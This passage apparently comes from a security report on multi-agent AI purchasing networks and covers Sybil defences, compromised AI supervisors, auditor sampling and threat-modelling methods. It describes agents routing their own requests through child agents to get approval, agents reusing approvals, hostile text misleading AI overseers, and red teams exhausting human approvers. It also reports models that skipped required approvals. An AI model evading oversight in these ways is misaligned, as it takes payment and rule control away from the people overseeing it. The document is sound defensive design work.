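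AgentValve also assumes a set of honest members, called TrustRoots, who receive the first capacity when the system starts. A new provider can pay one of them for its first incoming link. Somebody has to choose the TrustRoots, so AgentValve still needs part of the central authority that Douceur said was necessary.

### Deposits

A simpler defence is to make each identity expensive. If every supplier has to leave a £5,000 deposit with the registry, an attacker has to tie up £200,000 to register forty false ones. The deposit also discourages a member from cheating, leaving and coming back under a new name. Loiseau notes that an entry fee has the same effect.

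Deposits have the same weakness that Douceur found in puzzles, except that the attacker needs money instead of computing power. A party with forty times as much to spend can have forty times as many identities. A deposit large enough to stop a rich attacker will also keep out small honest suppliers. If the registry always returns the money, an attacker loses only the interest. So the registry has to confiscate some deposits, and someone has to decide when a member has cheated.

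Ramji and colleagues mention a scheme in which an outside evaluator checks each job before the seller gets paid, but its minimum charges of around a dollar make it too expensive for small payments. Xiong and colleagues recommend making the cost of influencing a score grow with the value of the payments that depend on it. This is sensible, but the ERC-8004 registry would need much better information about those payments than it collects now.

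### Credentials that prove personhood

The most direct defense is to bring back a central authority. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, perhaps by scanning their iris or inspecting a passport, and then issues exactly one. A registry can limit each credential to one vote or one bid. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, research papers proposed trusted certification more often than any other solution. The survey also points out that this defense depends on the authority giving each party exactly one identity, which Douceur didn't explain how to do.

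With this kind of credential, a registry can count people instead of agents. One person may have good reasons to run 88 agents, so the registry shouldn't admit only one of them. It can let them all work but give them one vote between them. Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend that ERC-8004 limit the influence of each principal instead of each account. However, suppliers are usually companies, and one person can own several. The manufacturer would need to know who owns each bidder, which a credential for an individual doesn't show.

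Privacy is the most common objection. To prevent duplicate enrolment, the issuer has to keep identifying data on everyone who has enrolled, and if iris scans leak, people can't replace their irises. Registries can also compare records to track members who show the same credential in every market. Cryptography solves much of the tracking problem. A member can prove that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one, and use a different pseudonym in each registry. Each registry can still recognise a returning member, but two registries can't match their lists. The issuer's enrolment records remain a risk.

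Credentials also give the issuer a lot of power. It can deny or cancel a person's credential, which shuts them out of every market that requires one. A corrupt employee at the issuer could create a thousand credentials for people who don't exist, and the registry would accept them all. Using several issuers weakens this power, but a person who enrols with five of them may get five identities. The issuer therefore belongs in the trusted base, along with whoever appoints it.

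People can also sell or lend their credentials. An attacker who needs four votes could pay four strangers to use theirs, and each credential would belong to a different real person. The limit of one per person still helps, because the attacker has to find and pay somebody for each identity instead of generating keys for free.

Ramji and colleagues object that even a perfect credential doesn't show how its holder behaves. It does make a record of behaviour more useful, because a supplier that cheats can't abandon its identity and start again under a new one. But Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that with a single overall score, members can use a reputation earned in one kind of work to commit abuses in another. For example, a supplier with one verified owner and two hundred successful deliveries of screws could win its first contract for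 engines and never deliver them.

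## Compromised supervisors, from access control to AI overseers

In the purchasing network, no money goes out until the finance department's supervisor approves the payment. This makes the supervisor the last defence against most of the attacks described so far, and an obvious target. Using an AI agent as the supervisor is new, but for over fifty years engineers have been designing programs that allow or refuse other programs' actions.

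### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guarding the building and the telephone lines wouldn't protect such a machine, because the attacker might be somebody with a legitimate login. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended designing these systems around a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

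- The monitor must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it always works.

GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, met none of these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when it was acting for a user. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would have meant checking 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was far too many. Several teams had also broken into the system.

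Even a perfect monitor can't stop people from misusing the authority they have. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), therefore recommended separation of privilege, which means requiring two keys held by different people or programs. A single accident, deception or betrayal is then not enough to compromise the protected information. Banks use the same idea for safe-deposit boxes.

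In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) made separation of duty central to commercial security. Lampson's purchasing example, in which fraud requires at least two people, follows the same rule. Clark and Wilson also wanted to prevent anyone who certifies a procedure from running it. They suggested choosing staff for a task at random, so that a conspiracy could succeed only by chance.

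### What an AI supervisor lacks

An AI orchestrator, a judge that chooses between other agents' answers, and a monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour all fail to meet Anderson's requirements.

Adding AI overseers does not by itself guarantee that the system always invokes them. A reviewing agent with its own network connection can act without going through the orchestrator. A judge sees only the answers that reach it, and a monitor may read the logs only after a payment has gone through. This is the easiest gap to close, because engineers can put a gateway in front of the payment system and remove every other route to it.

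Tampering is harder to prevent. Sealing a model's weights in secure hardware doesn't help much if an attacker can change the model's decisions by changing what it reads. A reference monitor also handles requests from malicious users, but it checks them against a list that the wording of a request can't change. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) reports that attackers can turn AI agents used for cyber defence against their own users.

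AI supervisors fall furthest short on the size requirement. A large language model has billions of weights and no readable source code. By contrast, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a control layer with 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules. Even at that size, design review missed four defects that testing exposed.

Telling a model to respect a separation of duties doesn't ensure that it will. Jing found that models instructed to require approval for dangerous operations usually allowed them without approval.

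An AI supervisor is still useful because a short list of rules can check that the payee is an approved supplier and that the amount matches the order, but can't tell a forged delivery record from a real one. The manufacturer can combine both kinds of check by making the supervisor's approval one of several conditions that a small conventional program verifies before releasing the money. A compromised supervisor could then block legitimate payments or approve improper ones that meet every other condition, but it couldn't send money to anyone who isn't an approved supplier.

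*Trident* (2026) uses a similar design for a single agent. Like CaMeL, it separates the model that plans from the one that reads untrusted data, but it adds a third model that writes the policy without access to the others' output. A deterministic reference monitor checks everything the models produce.

### How supervisors fail

| Cause | In the purchasing network | When a second supervisor helps |
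| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen administrative key | A thief approves payments, or changes which payments need approval | When the key doesn't control both supervisors |
| Hostile content | A delivery note contains text written to mislead the supervisor | When the second supervisor checks a different source |
| Flawed model | The supervisor accepts a kind of forgery that its model can't recognise | When the second supervisor doesn't share the flaw |
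| Corrupt or overloaded person | An employee takes a bribe, or approves payments without reading them | When the second person decides separately and has enough time |

Further tests of the model would not reveal a stolen key, because the theft does not change the model. The thief may not even need to approve a false payment. If the key can raise the limit below which payments go through automatically, one change to the settings could let thousands of false payments through. Changing the rules should therefore require at least as many people as approving the largest payment. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires two people to sign each policy and gives agents no write access to the policy store.

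A hostile instruction in a supplier's brochure can reach the supervisor through the orchestrator's summary, even if the supervisor never opens the brochure. Giving the supervisor the original documents lets it check the summary, but also exposes it directly to whatever the supplier wrote. It is safer for ordinary software to extract the amount, account number and order number and compare them with the manufacturer's own records. The AI supervisor can then handle the questions that need judgement.

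Replacing the AI with a person avoids the model's flaws, but people have limited attention. Someone who has to approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. An attacker can worsen this by sending many doubtful but harmless requests before the fraudulent one. One of the failures Reid and colleagues examine is oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene, and the AI Now Institute warns that people under time pressure may trust automated systems too readily or tire of approval prompts. The manufacturer can reduce the load by sending people only large or unusual payments. It should also record a person's decision before showing them the AI's recommendation, or the two approvals won't be independent.

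### Three supervisors and two approvals

Suppose each of three supervisors wrongly approves 5% of fraudulent payments, and a payment needs two approvals. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two approve a fraudulent payment is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, and the chance that all three do is 0.05³. Together these come to about 0.7%, or one-seventh of the rate for a single supervisor.

If the three always fail on the same payments, the rate is 5%, and the two extra supervisors add no protection. Real supervisors will probably fall between this case and full independence, since even models from different companies tend to make some of the same errors. If just one-fifth of each supervisor's failures have a cause that affects all three, the combined rate is about 1.5%, twice the rate for independent supervisors.

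The number of approvals also affects honest suppliers. The next table assumes that each supervisor wrongly refuses 5% of good payments too, again independently.

| Approvals needed | Fraud approved, independent errors | Fraud approved, shared errors | Good payments blocked, independent errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of three | 14.3% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 5% | 14.3% |

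These figures describe supervisors that make mistakes. If an attacker controls one supervisor, a fraudulent payment under the two-of-three rule needs only one mistaken approval from the other two, which happens 9.75% of the time. Requiring all three to approve cuts this to 0.25%, but the attacker can then use the compromised supervisor to veto every payment the manufacturer makes. Two of three is a reasonable compromise for routine payments, but unanimity is better for a rare, very large payment that can wait.

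Even the 5% is optimistic if the attacker can experiment, because it is an average over many fraudulent payments. An attacker who learns which kinds get through will send more of those.

### Choosing auditors at random

Having a panel of large models vote on everything is slow and expensive. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost by checking only the most influential agents' messages at first and by using a small random sample of auditors.

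Each auditor in the sample runs a small model and either passes the message or escalates it. If everyone passes it, the message goes ahead. If anyone escalates it, a full panel using larger models decides by majority vote. Dishonest auditors may coordinate with each other and with hostile agents, but they must make up less than a third of the auditors. They also must not be able to predict or influence the draw. Otherwise an attacker could wait for a sample made up entirely of its own auditors.

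If f of n auditors are dishonest, a random sample of m contains only dishonest auditors with probability C(f, m) / C(n, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m auditors from n. For large groups this is close to (f/n)^m. If 30% of the auditors are dishonest, a sample of four is all dishonest about 0.8% of the time.

If the manufacturer has twelve auditors, the one-third bound allows for three dishonest ones. Only one of the 220 possible samples of three consists entirely of dishonest auditors, so the risk is 0.45% for each message. An attacker who can try 100 times has a 37% chance of drawing that sample at least once. But if the honest auditors do their job, each failed attempt goes to the full panel, and the manufacturer can suspend the sender long before the hundredth attempt.

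That condition matters a lot because the bound counts only dishonest auditors, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that honest ones may all miss a sophisticated attack. If the honest auditors run the same model and all overlook a certain forgery 20% of the time, the attack succeeds at least 20% of the time, and the 0.45% makes little difference. Using the full panel doesn't solve this either, because with three dishonest auditors out of twelve, four mistaken honest ones are enough to produce a majority of seven to five.

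The experiments show how damaging a captured supervisor can be. Groups of six working agents, one of them hostile, answered common-sense questions while arranged in five layouts.

| Defence | Accuracy across the five layouts |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 89–92% |
| Attack, no defence | 65–69% |
| Attack, one judge that colludes with the attacker | 49–60% |
| Attack, MAS-Shield | 88–91% |

The groups did worse with a colluding judge than with no judge. In a separate test, the compromised auditor was chosen at random from six, so the single judge was usually honest, and accuracy was 83% to 86%. A single judge is therefore a good defence unless an attacker compromises it.

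MAS-Shield's results are encouraging but provide little evidence for its sampling bound. The main tests drew three auditors from a pool of six. The bound allows only one dishonest auditor in a pool that size, so every sample had at least two honest auditors and none could be entirely dishonest. The tests do support using two stages. The small models alone raised false alarms on 11% to 13% of harmless cases, and the full panel reduced this to 2% to 3%. When there was no attack, MAS-Shield added 13.9% to the running time, compared with 48.0% for ordinary majority voting.

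### One supervisor that sees everything

When supervision is split among several supervisors, each may see too little to spot a suspicious pattern. Suppose forty suppliers each bill the manufacturer £4,900, and all forty bills name the same bank account. If different supervisors handle different suppliers, every payment looks ordinary. A central supervisor could notice the shared account.

Yang and colleagues write in *SoK* that a local observer may miss behaviour spread across several agents or a long series of events. In *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), which studies data leaks in groups run by an orchestrator, only the orchestrator knows about all the agents. This allows clearer oversight but creates a single point of control that must stay reliable. A central supervisor can also act faster, since it can halt the whole group without getting several parties to agree.

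However, a compromised central supervisor can do more damage than a local one. A local supervisor can approve false bills from the suppliers it handles, while a central one can approve them from anyone and read every supplier's prices. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed a related principle of minimising the mechanisms that all users share and depend on. There isn't enough evidence to say how often a central supervisor's greater visibility is worth the extra risk. Yang and colleagues found relatively little direct research on attacks against the shared controls of agent systems.

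The manufacturer can keep most of the benefit of a central supervisor, which comes from what it can see, while limiting what it can do, which is the main source of risk. A central monitor could read every payment and delay one or require another approval, but have no power to approve anything. If an attacker captured it, the monitor might miss a fraud or hold up legitimate payments, but it couldn't send money. It could still leak what it reads, so it should get the account numbers and totals it needs to spot patterns, but not the price of each part.

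### Keeping approval apart from action

The same restriction should apply to the finance department's supervisor. It can approve a payment, but a separate program should hold the key that sends the money. Neither of them should prepare payments, which is the orchestrator's job.

*ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that agents rely on, doesn't let anyone, even an authorised reviewer, approve a version they wrote. It enforces this rule in the interface that changes a document's status, so altering the program on a user's own computer doesn't bypass it.

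Agents make such rules easier to evade. Jing cites an industry analysis which points out that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. The orchestrator could create a child agent, ask it to approve a payment, and appear to satisfy the rule. The two approvals therefore have to come from parties under separate control, with separate keys, and an agent must not be able to appoint its own approver.

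Each approval also has to cover one exact action. In an early version of Jing's system, an agent could get approval for a file, replace the contents and then run it. A later version let agents reuse old approvals. Jing fixed both problems by tying each approval to a fingerprint of the file and making the approval valid only once. For the manufacturer, an approval should name the supplier, account, amount and order, and expire once the payment system has used it.

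Jing's complete design reduced the success rate of disguised forbidden actions from 98.3% to 7.7%. Separation of duties accounts for only part of this reduction, because the rate was 30.8% without the operating system's own restrictions. The design also blocked 11.1% of legitimate tasks, and the tests did not cover colluding agents.

### Logs that a supervisor can't rewrite

If an attacker captures the supervisor, the manufacturer needs a reliable record of what the supervisor approved. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that such records were reliable, because a clever intruder in a computer can undo the damage and alter the record of it, unlike a thief who leaves visible damage when breaking into a filing cabinet.

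The log should therefore be on a machine where the supervisor and the other agents can't change or delete entries. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before it, as in Laws and colleagues' signed history. An administrator who controls that machine could still rebuild the entire chain, so the manufacturer should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor.

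A log can also lose entries without an attack. Jing's log silently lost 9.66% of the records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. The payment system should send the money only after the log confirms that it has stored the approval. Since a captured supervisor can give a false reason for its decision, the gateway should also record the documents the supervisor received.

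### Removing a supervisor

Somebody must be able to remove a compromised supervisor without its cooperation. If the order to revoke its authority goes through the orchestrator, the supervisor's own administrative account or the outside relay, an attacker who controls that route can block it. The people who can revoke a supervisor should have a direct connection to the payment gateway and their own keys, kept away from the machines that handle payments.

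This power is also dangerous, though less so if it can only stop things. One authorised person could be allowed to suspend a supervisor, but appointing a replacement should take several. The number of approvals needed for a payment must not fall when a supervisor is suspended. If payments needed only a majority of the remaining supervisors, an attacker who had captured one of the three and stolen a revocation key could suspend the other two and approve payments alone. If payments always needed two approvals, the same attack would stop them instead.

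The gateway also has to check whether a supervisor's authority has been revoked. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to check every access, and were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. If the gateway confirms a supervisor's authority only once an hour, an attacker may have almost an hour after the revocation to approve payments. Saltzer and Schroeder also recognised that cutting off access immediately can disrupt legitimate work, but a delayed payment usually costs less than a fraudulent one.

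Revocation doesn't undo earlier decisions. The manufacturer should hold any payments that the supervisor has approved but the bank hasn't yet sent. It then has to estimate when the compromise began and have someone else review everything the supervisor has approved since then, including any new suppliers, higher limits or permissions.

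## How lists of threats have been drawn up since 1999

Engineers can prepare for a threat, such as a compromised supervisor agent or a dishonest host, only if someone has listed it. Two general methods for making such lists, STRIDE and attack trees, appeared in 1999, and engineers still use both. Lists written for AI agents followed in 2025.

### STRIDE

In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) told Microsoft's product teams to check every design for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. The memo appeared in an internal journal. According to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, it did not become public for more than a decade.

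| Threat | Example in the purchasing network |
| --- | --- |
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | An attacker answers in place of the third reviewer |
| Tampering: changing data without permission | The relay alters a vote |
| Repudiation: doing something and credibly denying it | An employee lowers an approval limit and no log shows who did it |
| Information disclosure | A supplier reads a rival's prices |
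| Denial of service | The relay drops every vote |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one shouldn't have | A supplier's text makes the orchestrator prepare a payment |

*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes how to apply the six STRIDE threats to each part of a system. Engineers draw a diagram of the system's processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, and mark where trusted parts meet untrusted ones. They check flows and stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, outside parties for spoofing and repudiation, and processes for all six threats. Shostack (2008) says in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that non-experts can use the method, which is probably one reason it has lasted.

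In the purchasing network, the method works best at the relay. The engineers can find nearly everything a network attacker can do by checking the flow of votes for those three threats and the reviewers for spoofing. Because the registry is a data store, they will also ask whether somebody could add a false entry to it.

It works less well for the reviewing agents. To keep diagrams readable, Hernan and colleagues advise merging similar elements that use the same technology and sit inside the same trust boundary. The seven reviewers fit that description, so they become one box, and a reader of the diagram is unlikely to ask what happens if four of them fail together. Forty supplier agents also become one box, labelled "supplier".

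Hernan and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that parts which are each immune to a threat may not be immune once combined. Chu makes the same point about agents. In one of the survey's examples, a test of one agent shows only routine support tickets and a test of the other shows only routine refunds, so someone has to look at both to see the attack.

STRIDE's categories are broad enough to include some threats that its inventors had no reason to consider, but an engineer has to notice that those threats fit. For example, the 1999 memo lists running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process as a form of elevation of privilege, which is similar to prompt injection. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compared three methods on one system that used generative AI and found that the STRIDE-inspired method had no explicit entry for poisoned data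 in the workflow, though an analyst could file it under tampering.

The memo does mention malicious operators, but in a closing section on problems that software can't fully address. It warns that an administrator has "godlike powers" and can do damage that Microsoft's products could do very little to prevent. It adds that most security systems assume physical security. Kohnfelder and Garg wanted each team to say whether its product dealt with these problems, and why, but an engineer who works through only the six letters won't reach that question.

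### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways of achieving it underneath, each of which can have its own branches. Some branches are alternatives, while others are steps that the attacker must complete together. If each step has a price, a set of alternatives costs as much as the cheapest one, and a set of joint steps costs their total.

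Suppose the goal is to get a payment sent to the attacker's account, and the engineers estimate these prices:

- Change a supplier's bank details in the trade directory: £200.
- Mislead four reviewers at £500 each, and forge a delivery record for the supervisor at £300: £2,300.
- Bribe the employee who writes the agents' instructions for £15,000, and someone in finance for £10,000: £25,000.

Achieving the goal therefore costs £200. If the manufacturer accepts bank details only from a supplier's own registered agent, the first attack requires stealing that agent's key, which might cost £5,000. The cost of the goal then rises only to £2,300, because the attacker will switch to the second attack.

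Even £2,300 is too high. That sum includes a separate cost for misleading each of the four reviewers, but they all run the same model, so a text that misleads one may well mislead the others at no extra cost. In that case the attack costs £800. An attack tree that leaves out such common-mode failures will overstate the cost of defeating a vote.

Attack trees deal well with corrupt people. Schneier's first example, a tree for opening a safe, includes bribing the owner. A tree can include any of the seven adversaries, even a Sybil attacker if somebody asks how to obtain four votes easily, but the method doesn't prompt that question. Schneier recommends passing the tree to others, perhaps over several months, and accepts that they may still forget an attack. Each goal also needs its own tree, so the one above doesn't cover a rival who wants to read prices.

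The two methods can be combined. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applied STRIDE to each element of a healthcare system, added attacks from published catalogues, and used the results to build attack trees. This gives the people drawing the trees more to start from, but they still have to think of any threat that is missing from both STRIDE and the catalogues.

### Lists written for agents

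Huang (2025) argued in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* that STRIDE does not adequately cover the effects of interactions between agents, and proposed a framework called MAESTRO. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: models, data, agent frameworks, infrastructure, monitoring, security, and the marketplace where agents meet users and each other. Engineers work through a list of threats for each layer.

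Two months later, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025). The guide applies OWASP's existing list of threats to AI agents to groups of agents. *Overview*, a reference based on the guide, explains that the MAESTRO layers show where each threat arises and help engineers find threats that cross layers.

For the purchasing network, the marketplace layer is the most useful. It lists false ratings, tampering with the registry, and malicious agents that pose as legitimate services. It has no entry for Sybils, which are many agents run by a single party, though they often produce false ratings. The security layer covers the supervisor because it includes attackers who take over AI security agents. The infrastructure layer lists threats from people who break in, such as poisoned software images and hijacked machines,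 but none from the company that owns the machines.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) proposed 17 additions in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. They judged that the guide omitted ten of these threats and only partly covered the other seven. One omitted threat is a checking agent that inherits the power to act, as the supervisor would if it acquired the orchestrator's right to prepare payments. In another, a planning agent overrides a checker's objections. The additions also include harm done by defences, such as a filter that rewords messages to disrupt secret signals and loses an important qualification. The paper uses "insider threats" to mean agents that turn on other agents because their objectives conflict, not corrupt employees.

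Microsoft published its own list in 2025. It called the first version of its taxonomy of failure modes a continuation of work that began with a 2019 list for earlier AI systems. That version relied largely on interviews and forecasts. In June 2026 the company revised it after a year in which its red team, whose job is to attack systems in order to test them, had worked on deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven categories, including these:

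- A compromised agent exaggerates its permissions to an orchestrator that doesn't check them.
- A tool or plugin from outside contains hostile instructions in plain English, so a search for malicious code finds nothing.
- Material from early in a session biases later decisions, though no single step looks wrong.
- An agent reveals its tools or the conditions under which it asks for human approval. Often the testers only had to ask.

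The red team exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure. Testers wore reviewers down with requests, or split a dangerous action into steps that each looked too minor to review. In some tests, a hostile outside input led to serious harm, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after the agent was started. Microsoft therefore recommends basing approval requests on the actions the system is about to take, never on the agent's own description of them.

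This evidence is valuable because it comes from real systems, and Microsoft says it contradicted some of the earlier predictions. But it is biased, because a red team normally works for whoever runs the system, or with their consent, and so has little reason to treat them as the attacker. The update does not list malicious operators or Sybils among its failure modes.

### Following an attack from start to finish

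The September 2026 review by Yang and colleagues, *SoK*, organises attacks by their route. Each attack begins at one of four adversary positions (external, user, member or infrastructure), crosses one or more of six kinds of interaction, and ends in one of seven kinds of system-level failure.

| Kinds of interaction | Kinds of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Admission of agents or data | An attack spreads beyond where it began |
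| Messages | Supposedly independent agents are not independent |
| Shared or stored information | A group decision is corrupted |
| Transfer and use of authority | The system pursues the wrong goal |
| Group decisions | Private information leaks between parties |
| Monitoring and intervention | Authority has effects beyond its original purpose |
| | One party's actions deprive others of service |

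The false bank details from the trade directory are a good test case because they pass through three kinds of interaction (admission, messages and the use of authority) and end in the use of authority with effects beyond its original purpose. A list organised by component would include a problem with the directory and perhaps another with the reviewer. Tracing the route between them shows that the two problems are connected, and that a defence at any of several points could block that route.

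Yang and colleagues also sort attacks into four kinds by the part that interaction between agents plays. The first kind would do the same harm to a single agent, and the second gets worse in a group. The third appears only when several harmless pieces come together. The fourth, such as rigging a vote, makes no sense without a group. Knowing the kind of attack helps the manufacturer decide whether to repair one reviewer or change how the reviewers work together.

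The framework covers all seven adversaries. A dishonest host is in the infrastructure position, and Sybils enter at admission. But engineers still have to name the adversaries themselves, and someone who lists the relay under "infrastructure" may forget the company that owns the machines.

### Sorting by shared governance

In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort each interaction into a singular, federated or open tier of governance. The purchasing network has interactions in all three. Those among the reviewers and the orchestrator are singular, those with a supplier's agent that has signed up to the registry's rules are federated, and those with an unknown agent that a reviewer meets on the web are open.

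This approach is particularly good at showing who can fix a problem. The manufacturer can filter what its own agents read, but it has to agree with other firms on what "delivery" means in their messages, since two agents may otherwise use the word for different events without either detecting the mismatch. Tying every agent on the open web to a known owner requires public infrastructure that doesn't yet exist on any scale.

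The tiers help less with adversaries who cross them. Reid and colleagues discuss Sybil attacks under open environments, where one agent can pose as many satisfied customers. They warn that members of a federated system can return under new identities, but an adversary can also join such a system through many shell companies at once. The report also leaves out people who break the rules they agreed to, so no tier includes a corrupt operator.

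### What a longer list adds

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) catalogued 193 threats. They wrote a description of agent systems thousands of pages long, then prompted an AI model to look for threats in each part of it. This produced about 1,700 candidates, and one certified professional did the initial review.

Some entries are more specific than a shorter list allows. In one, a system approves requests automatically if nobody answers within two hours, so an attacker submits a dangerous request on Friday evening and the system carries it out long before anyone returns on Monday. An engineer who has read this entry will check the supervisor's timeout, and would not have thought to do so after reading only "elevation of privilege" or "compromised supervisor".

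Other entries overlap, such as two that describe suggestions that run tools without showing the user what they run. Checking 193 threats against ten parts of the purchasing network would mean answering 1,930 questions, and an engineer may tire and answer the later ones badly. The nine categories are mostly types of weakness, such as memory poisoning and data leakage, so the catalogue's length adds detail about how attacks work but doesn't lead anyone to ask who might carry them out. Nguyen and colleagues score other frameworks against the catalogue, but a high score shows only that a framework resembles it. As Hernan and colleagues observed, there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

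### Why operators and Sybils go missing

In this table, "in part" means that the adversary fits under one of the method's headings but the method wouldn't lead an engineer to it. The Microsoft column covers the failure modes named in the 2026 update.

| Adversary | STRIDE | MAESTRO layers | Microsoft | *SoK* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network attacker | Found | In part | In part | Found |
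| Hostile agents | In part | Found | Found | Found |
| Compromised model | In part | Found | In part | In part |
| Hostile content | In part | Found | Found | Found |
| Malicious operator or host | Set aside | Missed | Missed | In part |
| Sybils | Missed | In part | Missed | In part |
| Compromised supervisor | In part | Found | Found | Found |

Analysts who work from a component list ask how each part could fail. They can miss an operator who tells the orchestrator to favour a friend's firm, because the orchestrator is following its instructions, as it should, and no part has failed. The operator may not be on the diagram either, because operators usually commission it and think of themselves as the people it protects.

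Sybils are missed for a different reason. Each of the forty supplier agents has a valid key and passes every check. It isn't spoofing, since it never claims to be another registered agent. But all forty have the same owner, and inspecting any one agent won't reveal that.

NIST's guide to mobile agents, published in the same year as STRIDE, sorted threats by who attacks whom, so it covered hostile hosts from the start. Listing the parties in a system is a better starting point than listing its components, as long as the list also records how many identities each party can have.

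### A procedure that starts with the parties

1. List every party and every shared component. Include those that aren't on the diagram, such as the model's developer, the company that owns the machines, and whoever decides which agents may join. For each component, write down who can change it.
2. Suppose each party is hostile, one at a time. State what it can read, change, block, forge or create, what it knows, and how long its influence lasts. The STRIDE categories and the longer catalogues are most useful here, as reminders.
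3. State the numbers. How many agents or votes could this party control, and what would one more cost? Note anything that several agents share, such as a model, a host or an administrator.
4. Suppose plausible pairs are hostile together.
5. Write down what must still be honest for the security claim to hold. If the answer is "everything else", say so.

The second step covers accidents as well as attacks. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential harmful event, "malicious or otherwise", and an agent that goes wrong by accident can do whatever its permissions allow. The engineers should repeat the procedure when agents join or leave, or when the routes between them or their permissions change, because Yang and colleagues warn that a description of the starting state soon goes out of date.

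The fourth step has a precedent in the threat model for OAuth, a widely used protocol that lets one program reach a user's data in another service. Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt (2013) wrote *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* for the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. They assumed that any two of the protocol's three parties might conspire against the third. This covers only one party of each kind, so it leaves out two client programs working together against a server. The pairs considered should therefore also include two parties of the same kind, such as two suppliers.

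The purchasing network has at least ten parties and shared components: the seven in the original table, plus the suppliers, the model's developer and the owner of the trade directory. They form 45 pairs of different kinds, most of which can be dismissed quickly. A pair deserves attention if one member could pay the other, one owns the other, or the same person has access to both.

Here are the first three steps for two of the parties.

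| | Hosting company | Supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powers | Read and change any agent on its machines, copy keys, switch agents off | Write text that every reviewer reads, supply records about itself, register agents |
| Knowledge | Everything the agents know | Its own offers, and perhaps how the reviewers' model behaves, if it can buy access to the same model |
| Duration | The length of the contract, or longer if it keeps copied keys | As long as its text stays in an agent's memory |
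| Numbers | One company controls all nine of the manufacturer's agents | One firm can register many agents, and one text can mislead all seven reviewers |

The nine in the last row are the seven reviewers, the orchestrator and the finance department's supervisor. The hosting company can fake the vote, the count and the final approval, though these looked like three separate checks. If the company is hostile, only the bank can still be trusted, and it will pay anything that appears properly approved. As the network stands, its threat model has to list the hosting company as trusted.

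If a supplier acts alone, the manufacturer can still rely on the host, the employee who writes the instructions, the registry's admission checks and the warehouse's record of past deliveries.

Now suppose the supplier is working with that employee. The employee adds an instruction to prefer firms that offer 45 days to pay, and the supplier offers 45 days. To anyone reviewing them, the instruction looks like a sensible commercial preference and the offer's terms look ordinary. The reviewers vote honestly, and the supervisor finds nothing wrong. In this case, the manufacturer has to trust whoever approves changes to the instructions, and that person would have to know which suppliers stand to gain.

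## From each threat to a design constraint

Once the manufacturer's engineers know who might attack the purchasing network, they have to decide what the design must do about each attacker. The table lists the weakest constraint that counters each adversary acting alone, its drawbacks, and whom or what the manufacturer still has to trust.

| Adversary | Power assumed | Least constraint | Cost | Still trusted |
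| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network attacker | Reads, changes, replays or drops any message, but can't break encryption | Authors sign every message that matters, naming both parties and the purchase; silence never counts as consent | Managing keys; dropped messages delay payments | Whoever lists the keys, and the machines that hold them |
| Hostile members | Up to f members say anything, to anyone, in concert | Enough honest members to outvote f, voting on exact fields | Two or three extra agents for each traitor | The estimate of f, and whoever admits members |
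| Compromised model | Turns every agent that runs it hostile at once | No model fills enough seats to decide alone; reviewers hold no credentials and have no outside connection | Several models to buy and test | The payment gateway, and the models' separate origins |
| Hostile content | Puts text in front of any agent | Untrusted text can't choose an action or a payee | Fewer finished tasks, more questions for people | The gateway, the labels on data, and whoever answers the questions |
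| Malicious operator or host | Rewrites instructions, or reads and alters anything on its machines | Two people sign each change; no host runs enough agents to decide alone | Slower changes, several hosting contracts | The second signer, and the hosts' independence |
| Sybils | Has as many identities as it can pay for | Votes and credit belong to verified owners, not to agents | Enrolment checks, lost privacy | Whoever verifies owners |
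| Compromised supervisor | Approves or blocks anything in its remit | Its approval is only one condition for payment, and it can't pay, change rules or edit logs | Delay, and a second approver | The gateway, the log, and whoever can remove supervisors |

The gateway appears in three rows, so one fault in it could undo three defences.

### Which constraints depend on others

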